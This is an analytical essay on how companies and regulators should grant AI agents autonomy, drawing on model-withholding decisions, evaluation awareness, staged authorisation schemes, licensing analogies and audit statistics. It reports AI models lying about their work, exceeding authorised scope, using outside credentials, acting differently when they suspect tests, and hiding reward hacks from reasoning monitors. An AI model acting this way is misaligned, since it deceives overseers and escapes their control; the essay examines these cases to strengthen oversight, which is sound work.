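The clearest case of conduct overriding capability is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, after The Wall Street Journal reported earlier that day that it had cancelled the planned October launch. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help. A rule based on capability would therefore probably have given it more autonomy than its predecessor.

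OpenAI shelved a new model that "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without asking for further directions. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

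The second failure may matter more to the coding company. If an agent exceeds its permissions but reports this truthfully, an engineer can find and undo the mistake. An engineer who receives a false account of the agent's work may approve a change without knowing what it does. Requiring approval for every change therefore protects less well against a dishonest agent than against a careless one.

OpenAI plans to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the safety problems, so the decision did not discard the model's abilities.

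*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) agrees with OpenAI's decision not to release the model but argues that no private company should be making it. OpenAI had a strong financial reason to release the model, and a competitor facing the same results might have done so. Jackson would let governments assess models and decide which are safe enough to release. The case supports his argument more than it supports trusting the companies, because the public learned about a model that OpenAI held back but would have found it much harder to learn that OpenAI had released one it should have held back.

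OpenAI has since begun to let outsiders see more of its evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their evaluations should make bad results harder to overlook, although checking the evidence does not by itself give them the power to stop a release.

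### When models suspect a test

The main limitation of conduct tests is that models increasingly recognise them. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its results may be a poor guide to how it will behave in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic also found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and said this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

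The model could suspect a test and do the same thing anyway, so the 96% figure does not mean that its behavior changed in 96% of cases. Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring changes in behavior by examining the model's internal activity during the company's own audits. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, so readers cannot tell whether the model behaved better or worse than it otherwise would have.

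Without that estimate, a clean record is hard to interpret. Suppose the coding company runs 1,000 tests and sees no violation. If every test counts, it can rule out a violation rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the agent suspected it was being tested in 960 of them and only the other 40 count, the company can rule out only rates above about 7%. The second figure is probably too pessimistic, because an agent that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, but the company has no good reason to rely on the first.

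The same problem makes apparent improvements hard to interpret. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its permitted environment in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. When Anthropic and AISI investigated the incident in AISI's cybersecurity tests, they also found that newer models misbehaved far less than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have helped, and that AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

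A bad result can be ambiguous too. Jackson cites an AISI report that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, so it may have thought the attacks were harmless. AISI's Robert Kirk still found the behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked targets it had said were real.

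For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for AISI and concluded that models already threaten the validity of some alignment audits by adapting their behaviour to tests. The experts disagreed about whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide any meaningful evidence.

### Conduct measures are proxies too

Replacing capability scores with conduct scores would still mean relying on a proxy, because a conduct test uses behaviour in a limited set of situations to predict behaviour in others. It can mislead just as badly. In OpenAI's launch test, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, but in AISI's later simulations, which used different situations, it made more unauthorised attacks than earlier OpenAI models had. A company that had seen only OpenAI's result would have been far too confident in the model's conduct.

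The reply is correct, but some proxies are much closer to what a company needs to know. A company that uses a programming score to predict whether an agent will obey a prohibition must assume that skilled agents are obedient, which GPT-6.1 Astra's results contradict. If it instead tests whether the agent obeys similar prohibitions, it need only assume that the agent will behave at work as it did in the test. That assumption may be wrong, but the company can examine it and make the test more realistic.

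OpenAI's Deployment Simulation replays past conversations with a new model before release. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that this improved OpenAI's estimates of how often models would misbehave and made the models less likely to recognise that they were being tested. It also exposed one kind of misbehaviour before launch. For coding agents, OpenAI simulates tool responses so that the model's actions do not affect live systems. Past conversations may omit new kinds of request, and a more capable model may attract users who want different things from it.

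Evidence is also a better guide to the risk to users when it covers the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during staff use, this time with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged that those it missed were all minor. However, a monitor that works on known failures may miss new ones.

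AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes how OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and staff use, and with AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Combining these methods helps most if they have different weaknesses. A model may recognise a fixed test more easily than an ordinary request from staff, but fixed tests can repeat a thousand times a request that staff may never make.

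A failure should carry more weight than a pass. If the coding agent deletes a protected file in a realistic test, the company knows it can misbehave that way under at least some conditions. If it leaves the file alone, it may have respected the prohibition, suspected a test or had no reason to delete anything. A serious violation can therefore be enough to justify withholding a permission, while a clean record should be only part of the case for granting one. The company could build a better test by collecting past jobs from its own records in which a prohibition stood in the way of finishing, then replaying them with each new version of the agent before deciding what that version may do.

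## Granting authority in steps

The software company can let its coding agent change web pages without approval first, then payment code, then the customer database, and check the results before each step. Early mistakes then do less damage, and each step produces evidence from real work. The company still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and whether good work on web pages is a reason to trust the agent with a database.

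### Three schemes for AI agents

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. Zheng and colleagues also define five levels, A1 to A5, but by what an organisation permits the agent to do.

| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | What the agent may do (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans and directs the work, with help on request | Carry out a single task when a person calls it |
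| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and work, and can take over at any time | Recommend actions that people then carry out |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback and preferences when the agent asks | Carry out multi-step tasks under supervision |
| 4 | Approver: resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
| 5 | Observer: can watch the agent and switch it off | Act alone within policies that people set beforehand |

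The two schemes number their levels differently. Suppose the coding agent makes reversible changes by itself and asks an engineer before doing anything consequential. Feng and colleagues would put it at level 4, because the engineer is an approver, but Zheng and colleagues would put it at level 3. A company that mistook Feng's level 4 for Zheng's would give the agent more freedom than the label was meant to allow.

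High levels of autonomy are already common in some products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, uses a similar scale based on the user's role. It places chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. Users of five of the agents could not easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result.

#### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body would cap an agent's level of autonomy for one combination of model, instructions and tools in one working environment. If the developer added a tool that could change a database, the certificate would lapse until the outside body reviewed the new version. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

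Renewal would burden a company that updates its agent every day. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster review for minor updates, but someone would have to decide which updates are minor, and a one-line change to an agent's instructions can greatly change how it behaves.

A certificate limits how much an agent does without its user, but this does not necessarily limit harm. Feng and colleagues give the example of a level 5 agent that can earn money alone and a level 4 agent that can do so only after a user approves one step. If users approve without thinking, the two agents are about equally risky.

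#### Capability as a ceiling

Zheng and colleagues give a system's capability its own rating, from C1 to C5. A model that returns a result when someone calls it is at C1, and a system that can plan and finish open-ended work from a goal is at C4. A C4 system can have A4 at most. Reviewers start at that ceiling and ask whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they go down one level and ask again. A system that is too risky even at A1 has to be redesigned.

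ExxonMobil applied this procedure to an agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. When someone asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising program passes the request to one component that finds the gaps, another that reads the logs to work out the cause, and a third that starts a repair job. Each component alone is at C3, but together they turn a general goal into a plan and carry it out, so the reviewers rated the whole system C4, which made A4 the highest level it could be granted.

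At A4, the agent would start repair jobs without asking. A bad job could corrupt data that other systems use, introduce unnoticed errors, or waste a lot of computing power, so the reviewers judged the risk unacceptable and moved down to A3, where a person watches the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. They accepted A3 because people can check the agent's output against the true data, each component reasons for only three or four steps, and repairs are reversible. The company could also run the same agent at A2, where it would only recommend repairs, and raise it to A3 later without rating its capability again.

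The reviewers' argument is weak where it counts repairs as reversible, because they also worry about errors that nobody notices, and those won't be reversed. A3 is therefore only as safe as the checks against the true data.

A second ExxonMobil system had no such check. It helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oilfield reports a year, and equipment of the wrong size is very hard to replace once it is down a well. The reviewers rated the system C3 and allowed it only A2. Zheng and colleagues describe only these two applications and have not yet studied how much reviewers' decisions vary.

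A capability ceiling makes sense when a task needs the ability that the rating measures, but a general rating can be too strict for narrow work. A spam filter is a pattern-recognition model, so it would be rated C1 and limited to A1, which requires a person to start every task. Yet people have let spam filters sort their mail unattended for decades. Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may warrant more freedom within a tight scope, which seems to conflict with their ceiling. The coding company would do better to set a separate ceiling for each kind of work, based on how well the agent does it.

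#### Authority that depends on current evidence

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari argues that an agent should keep its authority only while the evidence that justified it still applies. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets the maximum authority, and software adjusts what the agent may do within that limit as the evidence changes.

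Accurate evidence may no longer apply when conditions change. Suppose tests showed that a trading agent was safe in calm markets. If the market crashes, those results are still accurate, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade alone. Shajari's system could respond by cutting the size of the agent's trades, requiring a person's approval or restricting the agent to recommendations, even though nobody had changed the agent.

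An approval can also become outdated before the system acts on it. Shajari gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. If the system approves an order under version 41 and the agent's trading limit falls while the order waits in a queue, the current version becomes 42 and the software that places orders rejects the old approval. The coding company has the same problem if an engineer approves a database change in the afternoon, a backup then fails, and the system runs the change at midnight.

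Shajari also treats authority as having many dimensions, such as spending limits, tools and the right to delegate. The coding agent could therefore gain the right to edit payment code and lose access to the database in the same week, which a single scale from 1 to 5 can't represent.

The drawback is that someone has to list what each permission depends on. If nobody wrote down that the permission to change the database assumes working backups, that permission stays in place when a backup fails. Shajari tested the system only on trading, with a simulated broker, and doesn't claim to have shown that it prevents harm in general.

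### How users grant autonomy in practice

Most people who use agents decide how much to trust them without a formal rating or certification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.) Anthropic thinks experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the rise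 in interruptions slight.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users' growing trust and more ambitious projects may also have contributed.

These figures can't show whether the trust was deserved, because Anthropic did not compare the harm done in sessions with and without approvals. They may not even show that individual users became more trusting. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users never want approvals and the other 800 always do. If 500 of those 800 stop using the product, the share of users working without approvals rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. Some of the rise may also come from users discovering a setting they would have wanted from the start.

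Anthropic also acknowledges that it sees only its own models, used Claude to classify the interactions, and can't tell whether a customer's staff check the work later. It estimates that 73% of the actions agents took through its programming interface had some human involvement and only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones.

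Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an outside study of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. In those sessions, Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work in about half. The two studies covered different users and used different measures, but a company that relied on the agent to ask when unsure would draw very different conclusions from them.

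Baumann and colleagues also scanned the code for security flaws. Code written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code written entirely by people. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the result does not support the hope that users give agents the most freedom where the agents are safest.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent has more autonomy than its stated level if people approve its actions as a formality. It suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and occasionally inserting a faulty proposal that the system will block even if the reviewer approves it. If the coding company planted 20 faulty changes and its engineer caught all of them, it could be 95% confident that the engineer misses fewer than about 14% of faults like those.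 If the engineer missed half, the company would lose less protection than it expected by ending the approval step.

### Graduated driver licensing

Many places license young drivers in stages. In California, teenagers can get a learner's permit at 15 and a half. They must hold it for six months and complete 50 hours of supervised practice, ten of them at night. At 16 they can get a provisional licence and drive alone. For the first year, they generally may not drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. or carry passengers under 20 unless an older licensed driver is with them. Unlike a single age limit, this system withholds the most dangerous kinds of driving for longer than the rest.

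Masten, Foss and Marshall compared fatal crashes across American states from 1986 to 2007 in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (*JAMA*, 2011). Compared with having no programme, the stronger licensing programmes, which restricted both night driving and passengers, were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers and 12% more among 18-year-olds.

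The fall in fatal crashes at 16 is more certain than the rise at 18. The 95% confidence intervals are 16% to 35% fewer crashes at 16 and 1% to 23% more at 18. But older teenagers drive more, so a smaller percentage can represent many deaths. Ignoring ages 17 and 19, the rise would cancel out the fall if 18-year-olds would otherwise have had about 2.2 times as many fatal crashes as 16-year-olds.

One explanation is that the programmes postpone practice. A teenager who has rarely driven at night or with friends may have to learn to do both at 18, without supervision. Another is that some teenagers wait until 18 to get a licence, because in most states the stages no longer apply by then, and so start driving alone with less practice than the programme would have required. A third is that the states with stronger programmes differed in some way that the researchers could not adjust for.

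The study could not settle this, because it counted crashes by age and did not follow individual drivers' licence histories. If teenagers are avoiding the programme, states could apply it to older beginners, as New Jersey does up to age 21. If they complete it but lack practice, states could require more supervised driving at night and with passengers.

Unlike a teenager, a coding agent usually doesn't learn from the work it does, because its underlying model doesn't change. Restricting the agent therefore mainly delays what the company learns about it. After a year of editing web pages, the agent may be as good with databases as it was at the start, and the company still won't know how good that is. The company can find out during that year by testing the agent on a copy of the database.

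### Permits for driverless cars

California also licenses driverless cars in stages. A manufacturer first tests with a safety driver behind the wheel, then without one, and only then can it offer the cars to the public. Each of the first two stages requires 50,000 miles of testing for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Robotaxi companies also need separate approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

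A manufacturer needs more than the required mileage to win approval. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, it must drive those miles throughout the conditions in which it intends to operate, including road types, weather and traffic. It must also submit a safety case and report the past year's collisions, hard braking and cases where a car got stuck. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the DMV must then be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define. Mileage therefore makes a manufacturer eligible for a decision, much as a capability rating does at ExxonMobil.

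A manufacturer that wants to change certain conditions of its permit needs new evidence. For an ordinary car, that means an updated safety case and another 25,000 miles. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, its speed, or where and in what weather it operates, without cancelling the permit.

According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), California will be the only state to require a specific number of test miles. Sidley also cites research showing that a fleet would need hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate its safety statistically. Americans have roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car has a lower death rate, a manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a death, which is 3,000 times the 100,000 that California requires. The required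 miles can reveal common faults, such as trouble with roundabouts, but they provide almost no evidence about the death rate. To judge that, the state has to rely on the safety case and on what happens after launch.

#### How Waymo lost the freeways

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had passed through all these stages. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a stretch of Route 101 that was closed for construction (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes another incident, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the incidents near the construction site involved no collisions or injuries.

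On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. This was the second halt to Waymo's California freeway rides in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

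Waymo's published analyses show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but an overall average like this can hide a problem on one kind of road. As an invented example, suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes, 5 of them on freeways, and Waymo's cars had 18 over the same miles, or 82% fewer. Ten of those 18 could have been on freeways, twice the human number, if the cars had about 92% fewer crashes everywhere else. Nothing in the reports suggests that Waymo's actual freeway crash rate was that high.

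Injury counts also leave out near misses. A car that enters a work zone and hits nobody adds nothing to the crash statistics, but it may kill a road worker next time. The DMV was right to treat repeated incursions as evidence in their own right, especially since Waymo had already tried to fix the fault.

The ban could lead to more injuries if Waymo's freeway driving was safer on average than human driving despite the incursions, because some passengers will travel by freeway with human drivers instead. The DMV limited this risk by withdrawing only the permission that the incidents called into question. If the coding agent mishandles the customer database, the company can likewise take away its database access and let it go on editing web pages.

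Waymo may find it hard to regain permission to drive on California freeways. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers Waymo's driverless-testing permit as well as its deployment permit, so the company presumably has to gather new evidence for California in simulation or with a safety driver. Neither method quite matches driverless operation around road crews.

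### How much clean experience is enough

How much evidence the coding company needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose skipping approval saves $10 of an engineer's time per change. If a bad change to a web page costs $1,000, the company breaks even at one bad change in 100. If a bad change to the database costs $100,000, it breaks even at one in 10,000.

With 95% confidence, *n* clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, so the company needs about 300 clean changes for web pages and 30,000 for the database. At 200 changes a day, that takes a day and a half for web pages and five months for the database. A rule that promoted the agent after the same number of clean changes at every step would be far too slow for web pages or far too quick for the database.

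A single failure raises the number of trials needed. With one failure in *n* trials, the 95% limit is about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 47,000 trials to show a rate below one in 10,000. With two failures, it would need about 63,000. Restarting the count after each failure and ignoring the earlier trials would make the agent look better than it is.

Requiring 30,000 clean trials also holds back many agents that are good enough.

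| True failure rate | Chance of 30,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

An agent three times as safe as the company requires would fail this test nearly two-thirds of the time. A longer trial that allowed a few failures would reject fewer such agents, but it would take more time and each failure could be expensive.

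The company can also be misled if it tests many versions. An agent that fails once in 10,000 changes has only a 5% chance of passing, but if the company tests 14 equally unreliable versions, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. The company should therefore count the versions it tries and give any version that passes a second trial before promoting it.

All these calculations treat the trials as independent. If the agent fixes the same spelling mistake on 1,000 pages, the company learns little more than it would from one fix. In the extreme case, 30,000 changes that came in groups of ten near-copies would count as 3,000 trials, and the company could rule out only failure rates above one in 1,000.

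### When success at one level doesn't carry over

Even 30,000 independent trials may include too few that test a particular permission. If 29,700 were changes to web pages and only 300 touched the database, the company can rule out only database failure rates above about one in 100. It should keep a separate count for each permission, since a large total can come almost entirely from easy work.

Supervision can hide failures as well. Suppose the agent proposed 30,000 changes, the engineer rejected 30 bad ones, and the incident log for the live systems is empty. Without the engineer, those 30 changes would have gone live, a failure rate of one in 1,000. When the company decides whether to end the approval step, it must count every rejected or corrected change as a failure and allow for others the engineer may have missed.

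An engineer who corrects each mistake also prevents the company from seeing how the agent handles the consequences. An agent that runs alone for hours may misread a log, make a change based on the misreading, and then try to repair the damage with a worse change. As the previous section explained, an agent may also behave better when its inputs suggest that people are watching.

The company can narrow the gap by testing the agent on the next level's work before granting it that level's authority. Before each database change they make themselves, engineers could ask the agent to write its own version, run that version on a copy of the database, and compare the results. They could then let it make a few live changes, without approval for each one, to records they can restore. California's driverless-testing stage plays a similar role, because a manufacturer must test its cars without a driver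 before it can offer them to the public. The agent's first unsupervised change to irreplaceable data would still carry some risk, so the company should first check whether it could back up that data.

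## Detecting when a proxy stops tracking competence

Once the software company stops requiring approval for its coding agent's changes, the agent's permission depends on evidence of its past performance. Its test score may keep rising while its real work gets worse, and with no engineer reading each change, nobody will notice unless the company checks.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant divided this problem into four types of failure (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Each type needs its own remedy. Raising the cut-off, the usual response when a system receives autonomy it isn't competent to handle, can make one of them worse.

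### Four ways a proxy fails

When a company picks its highest-scoring version of an agent, it selects partly for luck. This is regressional Goodhart, which occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose the company tests 20 versions on 200 tasks each, and every version has a true success rate of 88%. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The best of the 20 will typically score about 92% and pass the company's 90% rule. In live use, its success rate will seem to drop to 88%, although the agent has not changed.

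The remedy in *Embedded Agency* is "just use Bayes", which means combining the score with what the company already knows about its versions. If the versions' true success rates vary by only about one point around an average of 88%, a score of 92% suggests a true rate of about 88.6%. Retesting the top-scoring version on fresh tasks also works and requires less math.

Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because the score tracks competence over the usual range but not beyond it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. But if very large errors are much more common, following a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a better score tends to mean a worse result among the highest scorers.

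A test score can't exceed 100%, so its errors can't have a true power-law tail, but a leaked test can have a similar effect. In this invented example, ten of the company's many model versions saw the test answers in training. All ten score 99% but do poorly on real work.

| Cut-off | Ordinary versions that pass | Versions that saw the answers and pass | Share of passes due to the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
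| 90% | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 95% | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| 98% | 0 | 10 | 100% |

In this case, raising the cut-off makes a version that passes less trustworthy. The company should instead set an upper limit at the highest score it has compared with performance on live work, and review any version that scores above it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and competence rise together without the proxy causing the competence. The company might notice that versions which write more tests for their own code introduce fewer faults, and so decide to require a minimum number of tests per change. When its engineers then tell the agent to write more tests, it adds trivial ones and the faults continue, because the earlier versions' greater care had led them both to write more tests and to make fewer mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example with answer length.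 Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a program trained to grade answers may learn to reward length. Selecting for long answers then makes answers longer but not better.

In that paper's experiments, causal failure would have looked much like regressional failure, so the company could not tell from a weakening correlation which one it had. To find out, it needs an experiment, as doctors did with the heart drugs in CAST. The company could tell the agent to write extra tests on a random half of its jobs, then compare the faults in the two halves.

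In the adversarial form, someone or something manipulates the proxy. A developer might train on the test, or an agent might hide its mistakes from the monitor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats this as unlikely in its experiments because its models were not capable enough. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that current training methods encourage such manipulation, because they reward an agent for completing a task and penalise it only when an imperfect monitor catches a violation.

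Suppose an agent earns one point for finishing a task and loses two if it is caught breaking a rule, and breaking the rule raises its chance of finishing from 50% to 90%. Breaking the rule then gains 0.4 points on average and loses two points times the probability of detection, so training favours violations whenever the monitor catches fewer than one in five. A monitor that catches 30% is good enough at first, but training also rewards any behaviour that helps the agent avoid detection. If the monitor comes to catch only 10%, training favours breaking the rule, and more training has made the agent less safe. Baum doubts that alignment training solves this, because an agent that can distinguish it from ordinary task training may learn to obey the rules only during alignment training.

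The warning sign for the coding company would be that its monitor recorded fewer violations without a matching fall in customer complaints or unexplained changes to the database. The best remedy is to keep at least one check entirely out of training. A better monitor also helps, though Baum expects agents to keep finding ways to evade it.

An incentive to cheat doesn't determine how often models cheat. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but testers would also find less cheating if models had become better at hiding it.

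### Training on a model's written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an unusually clear case of a measure improving while the behaviour behind it got worse. The report analyses a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, called reward hacks, which earn a high grade without doing the task as intended.

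By the end of training, the model used 61% fewer shortcut-related terms in its reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. A monitor that looked for open discussion of shortcuts would have shown a large improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80.

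In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions. The run was small and separate from any production model, so the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere. The failure is closest to the causal form, since mentioning shortcuts does not cause a model to take them.

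The coding company could get a similar result by penalising its agent whenever a broken rule appears in the logs. The logs would then show fewer violations, but the engineers would lose one of their best ways of finding them.

### An audit with an alarm

To check whether the test score still tracks competence, the company has to compare it with the agent's performance on real work that plays no part in training. It can start by randomly sampling 100 of the agent's 1,400 live changes each week. If it selects them after the agent has finished, nothing in the tasks can reveal that they will be audited. The company must also keep the sample from the engineers who tune the agent, who could otherwise improve its performance on those tasks alone.

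People who did not build the agent then grade the changes without knowing its test score. Before they begin, the company writes down the success rate it expects from that score, based on how past versions performed. If versions that scored 92% on the test succeeded in 90% of live changes, the company predicts 90% for a new version with the same score.

Each week the company records the difference between the predicted and actual success rates, both overall and for each permission. It should decide before the first audit how large a shortfall will set off the alarm and which permission the agent will then lose, because people who see a bad result before agreeing on the rule can usually find a reason to dismiss it.

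Suppose the company predicts 90% success and the graders find that 80 of the 100 changes succeeded. If the prediction were right, the standard error, which measures how much the result varies by chance, would be

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. The shortfall of 10 points is therefore 3.3 standard errors. An exact calculation gives about a one in 500 chance of a result this bad if the true rate were still 90%. The company can be fairly sure that something is wrong, but not how wrong, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%.

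The measured success rate may also drop for reasons outside the agent. If new graders reject 5% of the good changes that the old graders would have accepted, a true success rate of 90% will be measured as 85.5%. The company can check for this by giving the new graders some changes that the old graders have already marked, mixed in with the new ones.

#### False alarms and slow declines

A false alarm is unlikely in any one audit but much more likely over a year of 52 audits. If the alarm is set at 84 or fewer successes, two standard errors below the prediction, an agent that still performs as predicted has an 88% chance of triggering it at least once a year. Setting the alarm at 81 or fewer lowers that chance to 21%. Getting it below 5% requires a threshold of 79 or fewer, which the 80 successes in the example would not trigger.

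That last rule is also slow to catch a modest decline. If the true success rate fell from 90% to 85%, the alarm would take about 15 weeks on average to go off. The company can catch the decline sooner by adding up small shortfalls over time, as factories do for quality control. It keeps a running total that starts at zero, and each week it adds the number of failures minus 12.5, halfway between the 10 it expects and the 15 it wants to detect. It resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 12. This would catch the same decline in five or six weeks on average, with less than one false alarm a decade.

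#### What the average misses

A success rate counts a misspelt heading and a deleted customer table as one failure each, so it can improve while the total damage increases. Ten failures that cost $100 each come to $1,000, but five failures come to at least $20,000 if one of them destroys records worth that much.

Random audits are also poor at finding rare disasters. If one change in 10,000 is disastrous, the agent will cause a disaster about every seven weeks, but an audit of 100 changes a week will include one only about every two years. The company should therefore log every serious incident and near miss separately, and have people check every change that could do great harm, such as a deletion from the database. Near misses matter, as Waymo's case shows. It lost its freeway access because its cars repeatedly entered construction zones, not because of its average crash rate.

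One serious incident should be enough to suspend the permission involved while someone investigates, even if the company has accepted a risk of one in 10,000 and should therefore expect an occasional disaster. The incident may have a cause that will recur, such as an error message that the agent always misreads, and a few days of investigation would do much less harm than losing a second table.

### Changes that should reopen the decision

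Even the faster alarm would let the agent make more than 7,000 unsupervised changes before it caught the decline from 90% to 85%. Some events make trouble likely enough that the company should re-examine the permission at once:

- A new training method can alter the relationship between score and competence, as reasoning training did for compute.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can change how well the agent follows prohibitions without affecting its programming score.
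- New tools can turn an old bad habit into a serious danger. An agent that guesses at file names does little harm until it can delete files.
- A larger computing budget gives the same model more time to reason or more attempts, so its record under the smaller budget may no longer apply.
- A new kind of task may need skills or restraint that neither the test nor the audits covered.

Rules based on training compute also need regular review even if none of these things happens, because better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability.

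Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* also lists changes to the agent's instructions, its persistent memory, the skills it has learned and the other agents it delegates to. This matters for agents that learn from their work, because they can change without anybody installing an update. Under the paper's scheme, an agent does not keep its authority after such a change merely because it has the same name and password.

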